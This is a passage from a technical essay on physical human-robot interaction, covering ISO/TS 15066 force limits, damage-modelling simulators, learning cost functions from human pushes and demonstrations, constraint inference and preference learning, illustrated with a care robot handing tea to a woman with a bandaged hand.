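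For the face, the specification's maximum force is 65 newtons, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reports. It also models the face as a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass $m_h$ of 4.4 kg. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains how such figures become a speed limit. The spring can absorb a certain energy before the force reaches its maximum $f$, and the calculation assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into the spring. For a robot of effective mass $m_r$, this gives

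$$E_{\max} = \frac{f^2}{2k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{k\,m}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

The figures for the face give an energy limit of about 0.028 joules. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg could then move at up to 0.14 m/s, and one of 2 kg at up to 0.20 m/s. This calculation is only an exercise because, according to slides by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, the specification does not allow any impacts to the head or neck.

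Designers can use such a limit to work out a safe speed before they build the robot, and a learning algorithm can use it directly as a cost or a constraint. A technician can check the finished robot with a force gauge, following a protocol such as COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021). If a worker complains of rough treatment, both sides can look at the same measurement.

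The limits in ISO/TS 15066 still depend on the vague word "pain", however. They come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers. Each volunteer had to decide when pressure turned into pain, and setting a limit meant reducing their varied answers to one number. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the suitable number is the third quartile, the force at which three quarters of the volunteers have already begun to feel pain. In that paper's own measurements, even this force was below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, while the most pain that people could bear was above them. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, describes the idea behind the specification as contact that "shall not result in pain or injury". Yet a robot can stay within the limits and still hurt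 most of the people it touches, though probably not badly, since very few of the volunteers who went up to the most they could bear had even minor bruises.

More research can improve these numbers. Fraunhofer IFF notes that some of them come from the literature without verification, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes newer studies that replace single limits with statistical ranges for each part of the body. But a designer with the full range must still choose a limit within it, and a limit that protects 75% of people may not protect a frail woman in an armchair.

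The limits also cover only what a force gauge can measure. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked at a 2016 conference whether a robot with safely limited force is still acceptable when it is holding a knife. The care robot's cup raises a similar question, because hot tea can scald someone without any force from the gripper. The tables also have no entry for "frighten", the other half of the care robot's rule.

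## Factors missing from the model: learning costs from physical correction

Practising on real people might teach a robot about harms that a force gauge misses, such as scalding or fright, but the robot would have to cause some harm to learn this way.

Suppose the care robot frightens the woman in 1% of handovers at one speed and 2% at a higher speed. To tell these rates apart with conventional statistical reliability (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference), the robot needs about 2,300 handovers at each speed, and it will frighten her about 70 times in total. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need ten times as many handovers and would still frighten her about 70 times. Because the robot learns from the frights, a gentler one would learn more slowly without doing less harm in total.

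### Simulators that model damage

Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a dropped cup costs nothing. In most simulators, however, the cup doesn't break either. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, point out that a robot can therefore succeed at a simulated task by slamming doors and crushing eggs. They wrote a plug-in that gives every object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100 and falls to 0 as damage accumulates. The mechanical damage in one time step is

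$$d = \Lambda \max(a F_{\parallel} + b F_{\perp} - E,\; 0)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a knock or a fall, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how sensitive the object is to each, $E$ is the load it tolerates, and $\Lambda$ is the rate of damage above that load. For example, if a hypothetical cup has $a = b = 1$, a tolerance of 20 newtons and $\Lambda = 0.5$, a squeeze of 30 newtons takes 5 points off its health at every step and destroys it in 20 steps. Similar formulas cover heat and spilled liquid.

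The scores revealed damage that ordinary tests miss. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. When Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the reward, reinforcement learning raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost 0% to over 80% for placing a plate. The rate rose only from 13% to 33% on a harder task, putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects.

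They also tested two policies on a real arm, both trained to imitate human demonstrations from the simulator. One learned from people who could not see the health scores, and the other from a set that excluded every episode with noticeable damage. Real objects have no health scores, so the team counted visible accidents, such as toppling something fragile or spilling water on a laptop. Over 20 trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% and the second in 15%, and they completed the task at similar rates.

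Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate the physics and that users have to set each object's parameters manually. A more serious gap for the care robot is that the plug-in tracks the health of objects and of the robot, but not of people. An engineer could add a hand to the scene, but would then have to choose the load that a hand tolerates, which is the same problem as setting a pain limit. A bandaged hand would need a different limit from a healthy one. Fright would need a separate formula, and nobody knows what its inputs should be. The robot can use the simulator to practise avoiding modelled damage without causing harm, but it cannot learn there about a factor that the designers left out.

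### Learning from a push

The woman in the armchair knows about some of those factors and can act on them by pushing the arm away. Most robots that work near people would learn nothing from her push. They use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. It gives way when she pushes and returns to its planned path when she lets go.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people usually push a robot because its plan is wrong, so the robot should change the plan. Their five-step method, which the team first presented in 2017, treats a push as evidence about the person's cost function. They write it in terms of reward, but this section uses cost to make it easier to compare with the earlier sections.

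1. The robot scores each path $\xi$ with a weighted sum of features, $C_\theta(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi)$. Each $\Phi_i$ is the total of one feature along the path, such as height above the table, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The robot plans the path $\xi_R$ with the lowest cost under its current weights $\hat\theta$.
2. The person pushes the arm, and the robot measures the push as torques at its joints.
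3. The robot works out a corrected path, $\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$. The vector $U_H$ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. The matrix $A$ spreads the change to neighbouring points, so that the whole path bends smoothly while its ends stay fixed, and $\mu$ sets how far it bends.
4. The robot changes its weights in proportion to the difference in features between the two paths:

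$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

5. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that for the rest of the task.

The rule in step 4 comes from a simple statistical model. It assumes that the person prefers the corrected path, and that a correction is exponentially more likely the more cost it saves. It also assumes that the true weights are probably close to the current ones, with a variance of $\alpha$. Writing $\Delta\Phi$ for the difference in features, the most probable weights are those that maximise

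$$-\theta \cdot \Delta\Phi - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The step size $\alpha$ therefore expresses how wrong the designer expects the current weights to be.

Learning a cost, unlike remembering the corrected path, lets the robot apply a correction in new places. If someone pushes its arm down towards one table, the robot will also keep the arm low over the next table without being pushed again.

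Losey and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. In the first study, ten people corrected the arm in three tasks: keeping the cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Each person worked with a learning robot and with one that used only impedance control. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the correct one ($p < 0.0001$ for each). The participants' average ratings on seven-point scales, where higher is better, were as follows.

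| Scale | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. These are large effects for ten people, though all ten had technical backgrounds. The researchers also decided what the correct behaviour was and showed it to the participants before each task. Most importantly, the robot's cost function already contained the feature that needed correcting. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn from pushes how much a known factor matters.

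People also push imprecisely. Someone who pushes the arm down to lower the cup may tilt it by accident, and the update in step 4 treats the tilt as intentional. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy user, this cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a second study, with 12 people, it gave better final weights when both height and tilt were wrong at the start. When only height was wrong, the robot was better at leaving the tilt alone but worse at learning the height.

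### The bandaged hand

Now suppose that the woman has a bandaged hand resting on the table, and that the robot's cost function has only one feature, height above the table. The arm comes too close to the hand, so she pushes it up and away. The height feature rises from 0.2 to 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on height changes by

$$-0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.15$$

A positive weight penalises height, so the robot now has less reason to keep the cup low. It has learned a preference she doesn't hold, and will tend to carry hot tea higher even when her hand isn't nearby.

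What the robot learns also depends on which way she happens to push.

| How she moves the arm away from her hand | Height before and after | Change in the height weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up and away | 0.2, then 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Straight sideways | 0.2, then 0.2 | 0 |
| Down and away, when her hand is on a cushion above the arm | 0.5, then 0.2 | +0.15 |

She pushes for the same reason each time, but the robot learns to carry the cup higher, learns nothing, or learns to carry it lower. After the sideways push, the robot returns to the path that made her push. More pushes of the same kind will not help, because they cannot change the weight of a feature that is missing from the model. Updating only one feature at a time does not help either, because the method can choose only from the features in the model.

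She, her nurse and anyone else in the room would agree that the arm was too close to the hand, so the case is not vague. Of the four ways an evaluation can fail to be crisp, only a missing factor applies here.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe almost the same situation. A person pushes a robot to keep it away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. It detects that the cup is now nearer the table, and learns to carry it low. They call this a misspecified hypothesis space, meaning that no setting of the weights matches what the person wants. They add that more careful statistics about the weights will not solve the problem. Even a full probability distribution over all possible weights only shows how well they fit relative to one another, and all of them may fit badly.

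### A confidence parameter

The remedy is to let the robot conclude that none of its hypotheses fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from a standard model of an imperfect person. If the robot's planned motion is fixed, the probability of a push $u$ is

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}}{\int e^{-\beta C_\theta(\bar u)}\, d\bar u}$$

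where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the path that results from the push, plus a charge for the person's effort. When $\beta$ is 0, every push is equally likely, as if the person pushed at random. When $\beta$ is very large, the person almost always chooses the best push for the weights $\theta$. Designers normally fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead infer it together with the weights, by Bayes' rule:

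$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $b$ is the robot's probability distribution before the push and $b'$ the distribution afterwards. If some set of weights explains the push well, probability moves to those weights and to high values of $\beta$. If no set of weights explains it, probability moves to low values of $\beta$ for every set. Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence.

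For example, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the woman wants the cup high or that she wants it low. She can push up, down, left or right. If she wants it high, pushing up costs 0, pushing sideways costs 1 and pushing down costs 2. If she wants it low, the costs of up and down are reversed. Let $\beta$ be either 0 or 3, with all four combinations of hypothesis and $\beta$ equally likely at first.

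She pushes left, away from her bandaged hand. Under either hypothesis about height, the probability of that push is about 0.045 if $\beta$ is 3 and 0.25 if $\beta$ is 0. The probability that $\beta$ is 3 therefore drops from 50% to 15%, and a second push to the left brings it to 3%. The two hypotheses about height remain equally likely, which is right because the pushes had nothing to do with height.

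If she pushes up instead, because that is the easiest way to clear her hand, the probability that $\beta$ is 3 rises to 65%, and the probability that she wants the cup high rises to 82%. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, the probability that she wants the cup high would rise above 99%, so inferring $\beta$ makes the robot more cautious, but her push still makes it more confident that she wants the cup high when she does not.

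The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues use an approximation based on wasted effort. They compute the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimate the confidence as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ the weight on effort. To simplify, treat the push as a force on the gripper, and suppose that only its upward part affects height. If the woman pushes with 3 newtons upwards and 1 newton sideways, the difference in the brackets is $10 - 9 = 1$. If she pushes with 3 newtons upwards and 10 newtons sideways, it is $109 - 9 = 100$, so the estimated confidence is a hundred times lower. A person who cared only about height would hardly have put so much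 effort into pushing sideways.

The robot then scales its update by the probability $w$ that its features explain the push:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\, \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

If $w$ is 0.1, the height weight in the bandaged-hand example falls by 0.015 instead of 0.15. To calibrate $w$, the team told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. Pushes about features that the robot had gave a significantly higher $\hat\beta$ than pushes about features that it lacked ($p = 0.0017$).

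In the main study, 12 people corrected a seven-joint arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's cost function lacked the feature needing correction. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the correct behaviour than one with a fixed $\beta$ ($p = 0.001$), and its weights shifted less. When the feature was present, the two robots performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method ($p = 0.0046$), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

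Those ratings make sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning a false lesson but doesn't teach it the correct one. Safety then depends heavily on what the robot does next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every hypothesis. A robot doing a task near a person could instead dismiss the push and carry on. With the bandaged hand, dismissing the push would send the arm back towards the injury. A rule-bound agent should stop, even if it also stops for many pushes that were merely clumsy.

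### When a missing factor looks like noise

Poor demonstrations can also lower the robot's confidence, even when no factor is missing. Bobu and colleagues applied their method to complete demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. In one task, the aim was to avoid a laptop, and the robot's features included the laptop. Ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence and the correct weights, but the other two passed too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the most probable value of $\beta$ was around 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The robot still found the right weights.

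People also gave demonstrations that looked poor when they had to keep the cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's feature drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. The robot had the right feature and people understood the task, but the robot's feature defined "close to the table" differently than they did.

The opposite error, being confident in a wrong explanation, is more dangerous. In another test, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. If the laptop later moves, the robot will keep the cup away from the laptop's new position and ignore the person. Paths that didn't avoid the laptop correctly gave low confidence.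 Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Bobu and colleagues admit that this limitation is fundamental. A person may want something outside the robot's hypothesis space, while the robot still explains the input fairly well and attributes the remaining mismatch to slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as hypothesis spaces become more expressive. A cost function with 200 features is less likely than one with three to lack the feature that matters, but it is more likely to contain some combination that fits any given push, which makes a missing feature harder to notice.

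They propose collecting more input, and more varied input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it. That is reasonable for preferences about where to carry a cup, but the woman with the bandaged hand would have to fend off the robot arm repeatedly, from different angles.

### Can newer methods reveal an unnamed factor?

Several studies from 2026 aim to get more information from a person than a single push provides. They differ in how much must be built into the robot's model beforehand.

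In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about features that people may have neglected. If someone guides the arm across a table several times and always keeps the cup upright, its tilt varies little, so the person was probably paying attention to it. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in two kinds of simulated demonstration, those that controlled the feature and those that did not. It then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations.

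In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation (−0.018) or first showed people what it would do (−0.016). Much of the benefit came from the learning algorithm, which gave extra weight to the feature the robot had asked about. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

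The method can reveal that people have neglected a factor only if that factor is already on the robot's list. The robot could ask about the bandaged hand only if someone had supplied "distance to the bandaged hand" as a candidate. In simulations with extra objects on the table, Merker and colleagues also used a language model to remove irrelevant features, and told it to reject any feature whose relevance was unclear. This spares people pointless questions, but for a robot that must never hurt anyone, it would be safer to keep the unclear features.

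In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied when people intervene, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into matching holes. They trained a model to predict the moment of intervention from the arm's motion, including its direction, smoothness and path efficiency. Combining the timing with where the person first gripped the arm and the direction of the initial movement gave a better estimate of the intended hole than either source alone, except when the data included corrections from the very end of the motion. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because the arm was already at the hole.

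This method infers where the arm should go, so it would not discover that a bandage matters. A push when the model predicts none could be a useful warning that something is missing, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The warning would also be unreliable, because the timing of a push depends partly on what people think of the robot. In Wang and colleagues' earlier work with the same data, people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

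People can also have preferences about timing. The woman might want the arm not to approach until she has looked up. Losey and colleagues say their method cannot handle preferences about the timing of a movement without a different way of inferring what the person intended, partly because their features are sums along the path. If the only features are height and distance, a ten-second pause beside her chair adds the same amount to the cost whether it comes before or after she looks up. A designer could add a memory state, as in a reward machine, but would first have to specify the event that the robot should record.

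The most promising approach for unnamed factors changes the scene instead of the robot's movement. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, replay the same motion while a person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The arm's height, speed and posture are the same before and after the edit, so only the moved object can explain why the motion became acceptable. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the teaching examples were robot movements, none of the learning models identified which object mattered. When the examples were edits that moved the laptop, a model that used the arm's position relative to each object came close to the right answer, but three other models did not. Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known how well ordinary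 users would do.

With this method, the woman could move a virtual copy of her hand out of the arm's way, and the robot could learn to avoid the hand even though nobody had listed distance from it as a feature. Feature Expansive Reward Learning, an earlier method that Ngui and colleagues build on, can also create new features. A person guides the arm along a few paths, each starting where the missing factor is strong and ending where it is weak, and a neural network learns a quantity that falls along every path. Low situational confidence could prompt the robot to ask for such paths. These techniques are the best available answer to premise 3 because the designer no longer has to think of every feature in advance.

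The newer models still depend on what the robot records. In another of Ngui and colleagues' tests, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The earlier method has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same behaviour for open and closed cups. Two of the newer models, which had that input, made almost no error with the closed cup, but Ngui and colleagues had manually specified which attributes each object could have. Whether a hand is bandaged is another such attribute. If the robot records only hand positions, it may learn to avoid all hands, including the healthy one she holds out for her tea.

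Someone also has to notice that a factor is missing and know how to demonstrate it. Each teaching path has to start where the factor is strongest, in this case with the arm right next to the injured hand. Ngui and colleagues collect their examples in extended reality, where a virtual arm cannot do any damage.

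## Learning ethical costs from demonstrations and comparisons

An algorithm can also infer a cost function without anyone pushing the robot, either from observations of how people behave or from people's comparisons of recordings of the robot's behaviour. If either method supplied the ethical cost that designers cannot write, premise 4 would be false.

### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. In their example, a designer rewards a shopping robot for finding goods and paying for them, and the robot learns everything else, such as helping a lost child or reporting a wet floor, from records of ordinary people. These data are easy to collect because the people recorded can be wandering around a shopping district and need not be doing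 the robot's task.

The algorithm treats each recorded action as a vote. From the votes it estimates $P_H(a \mid s)$, the probability that action $a$ is the right one in state $s$. It compares this with $P_Q(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes that action under its present policy, and adds a shaping reward to the task reward:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_Q > P_H \text{ and } P_H < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q < P_H \text{ and } P_H > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

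Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the human ones, and $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the strength of the adjustment. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent loses reward for actions people almost never take and gains reward for actions they almost always take.

Wu and Lin tested this in three simulated tasks. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, past 16 babies, five of them crying. It earns 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, so without shaping it has no reason to avoid walking over a baby. With shaping, it walked over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as quickly as it did without shaping. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people in the data, because it planned a whole route while they reacted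 only to babies next to them.

In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car overtakes traffic on a road where injured cats lie in some of the lanes. With shaping, the car hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions. In *Driving and Rescuing*, the car has to drive towards confused elderly people to pick them up. With shaping, it rescued many more of them but earned slightly less task reward.

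However, the "people" in these experiments were synthetic. In the milk task, they were random walkers that avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones with a probability of 0.95. In *Driving and Avoiding*, Wu and Lin made the trajectories by hand, following a rule that gave avoiding cats priority over avoiding collisions. The agent therefore recovered ethical rules that Wu and Lin had put into the data. The experiments are good evidence that shaping can transfer a regularity from data to an agent, but they do not test the assumption that real behaviour is mostly ethical.

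The formula for $P_H$ also exaggerates majorities. With a confidence setting $C$, which Wu and Lin put at 0.95, it is

$$P_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \ne a} \Delta_j}$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the number of votes for action $a$ minus the average for all actions. Suppose that three carers enter a bedroom without knocking and a fourth knocks. The values of $\Delta$ are 1 and −1, and the formula gives a probability of 99.7% that not knocking is right and 0.3% that knocking is. With $\tau_n$ at 0.01, the robot would lose reward for knocking. More data makes this worse, since a split of 60 to 40 gives odds of more than a trillion trillion to one.

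Some right actions are rare. People seldom break windows, for example, but someone trapped by a fire should break one to escape. If the robot's state does not record smoke, the algorithm will count breaking the window as something people almost never do, even during a fire.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward behind the behaviour instead of copying what is common, but several rewards can fit. Suppose a nurse always chooses a slow handover over a fast one. Both of these rewards explain her choice:

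$$R_1(\text{slow}) = 1, \quad R_1(\text{fast}) = 0$$

$$R_2(\text{slow}) = 1, \quad R_2(\text{fast}) = -100$$

Suppose the medicine is late one day, and a fast handover is worth an extra 5. A robot that has inferred $R_1$ will hurry, because 5 is more than 1, but one that has inferred $R_2$ will not, because −95 is less than 1. The nurse's past behaviour gives no reason to prefer either reward function. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that even a reward of zero for everything fits the observed behaviour, since every behaviour is then optimal.

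The usual remedy, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose a behaviour $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. If the nurse hurries once in 100 handovers, the best estimate of the difference in reward between not hurrying and hurrying is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If she never hurries, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so the estimate depends on the limit the designer sets. Someone who never breaks a rule therefore reveals very little about how bad it would be to break it.

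Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they inferred how simulated drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm reproduced this driver's routes but inferred weights of 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency. Fast roads also save fuel on this network, so the same routes fit either motive. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, but they would probably do worse in a city where driving on fast roads used more fuel.

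### Consent, memory and what might have happened

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object to relying on inverse reinforcement learning for ethics at all. Like Arvan, they argue that a machine that learns from people picks up their faults. They imagine a shop where a trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to the customer, and a thief who gets caught loses 100. Stealing then has a higher expected value than buying if the chance of getting caught is below 30%. An algorithm trained on the behavior of customers who act on this calculation will learn to shoplift.

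Arnold and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that people judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what someone would have done in other circumstances). A nurse may never have held a patient down because she thinks it is always wrong or because she has never needed to, and the record of her behaviour would be the same either way. They add that norms exist partly so that nobody has to experience the forbidden act, and a robot should not need trial and error to learn not to stab anyone.

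They also argue that many norms depend on the past. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this with a simulated care robot that should give care only while a person consents. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal, so the robot has to remember the last one. Its state includes any signal at the present step and whether it has just given care, but no earlier signal. In each of 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm was given 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the resulting policy did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

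Kasenberg and colleagues favour an alternative, norm inference, which searches for a temporal logic formula, preferably a short one, that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. Because such a formula can refer to earlier events, it can in principle express the consent rule. They showed the first method failing on this rule but did not show norm inference finding it, and they expected the search to take a long time. They tested norm inference on a 4-by-4 grid where the demonstrator was maximising random rewards and followed no norm. In many of the 50 trials, following the inferred norms earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator did.

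An obvious reply is to give the robot memory, as a reward machine does, by adding the person's current consent to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers cannot know in advance which past events an unknown norm will depend on, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. Any designer of a care robot would think of consent, so the reply seems right in that case, but their answer seems right about norms that nobody has anticipated. Norm inference has a similar weakness, though, because it builds formulas out of propositions such as "consent given" and so cannot discover that an earlier event matters unless the robot records that kind of event.

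### Inferring constraints

More recent methods infer both what people want and what they refuse to do. Shah and colleagues assume that people have different preferences but obey the same prohibitions. Their algorithm groups demonstrations by apparent preference and then tests, for each place nobody visited, whether forbidding it would make the observed routes more probable.

For example, suppose there are ten equally attractive routes through a building and six of them avoid a wet floor. If 20 people choose freely, they all avoid it with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. If the wet floor is forbidden, the probability is 1, so a prohibition explains the data much better. But suppose only one of the ten routes passes a certain window and all 20 people happen to miss it. The probability of this under free choice is $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, so a prohibition again explains the data better,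 though nothing is wrong with walking past the window. The designer therefore has to decide how much better the explanation must be before a prohibition is inferred.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with 20 demonstrations, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. Over 50 runs, the algorithm found about 96% of the forbidden squares. About 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were safe, but those errors are on the cautious side. More worryingly, it can mark a place as forbidden only if no demonstrator entered it. If one careless person in a thousand walks across the wet floor, the algorithm can no longer infer that the floor is forbidden. This makes it more sensitive to a single bad example than ethics shaping, which is vulnerable when most of the examples are bad.

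*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents an algorithm that infers constraints directly from what people could have done but didn't. It learns how the system moves and generates behaviour that is close to each demonstration but would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not choose this behaviour, the algorithm treats it as probably forbidden. For example, if a nurse always stops the cup 40 centimetres short of a patient's chest, although going further would finish the job sooner, there is probably a limit at 40 centimetres. The robot can learn this without seeing or causing a violation. In simulated robot control tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier ones that also learned from fixed data.

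The inference is sound only if the expert is close to optimal and, in the main version, if the algorithm is given the reward. A nurse might stop at 40 centimetres because of a stiff shoulder rather than for an ethical reason. The method addresses only part of Arnold and colleagues' objection, because it compares actions by their reward in the same situation, and they asked what the person would have done in a different one.

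Arnold and colleagues themselves proposed combining learning with explicit norms. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) developed such a hybrid in *HAVA*, where people write the safety and legal rules and an algorithm learns social norms from human data. If the agent picks an action that breaks a written rule, the program substitutes the closest permitted action. If the agent breaks a learned norm, its "reputation", a number between 0 and 1, falls. A lower reputation reduces the agent's later gains until good behaviour restores it. The reputation is part of the state, so the state reflects the agent's past violations. The designer sets how fast the reputation recovers. In a traffic simulation, an agent whose reputation recovered in 15 steps broke learned norms more often than one whose reputation took 45, so the recovery rate works much like the size of a penalty.

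### Comparisons and hidden context

Comparisons avoid some of these problems because people can judge behaviour that nobody would demonstrate. They can watch a recording of a simulated robot spilling tea and say that it is worse than a clean handover. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

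$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose score is 1 higher than the other's has about a 73% chance. The algorithm picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The model treats disagreement as noise around one true score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied disagreement that comes from hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model (most simply, the judge's identity). They proved that in this case the learned scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that here means ranking options by their average probability of winning against the others.

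If judges compare every pair equally often, the algorithm fits the scores so that each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual win rates. The fit does not take into account how much anyone gains or loses.

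Suppose that nine people in ten gain 1 from a fast handover, because they dislike waiting, and one in ten loses 100, because it terrifies them. A slow handover is worth 0 to everyone. In a comparison, the fast handover wins by 90 to 10, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Its average value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -9.1$$

A robot that maximises the learned reward will hurry. If the frightened tenth lost only 2, the average would be +0.7 and the comparisons would be the same. This illustrates another theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, that no algorithm given only the choices can always rank options by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

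Like Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, a Borda count depends on which options the designer includes. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer a fast handover to a slow one and 40% prefer the slow one, so the fast handover wins. The designer then adds recordings in which the robot leaves the cup on a table. The 60% rank this last, and the 40% rank it between slow and fast. The fast handover now wins 60% of its comparisons on average. The slow handover wins 70%, because it beats the fast one 40% of the time and the table every time. The learned reward now favours the slow handover, although no judge has changed their preference between fast and slow.

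Comparisons work well when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, the learned order matches the order of average values if the variation between judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Fright is different because it affects some people, and some handovers, far more than others.

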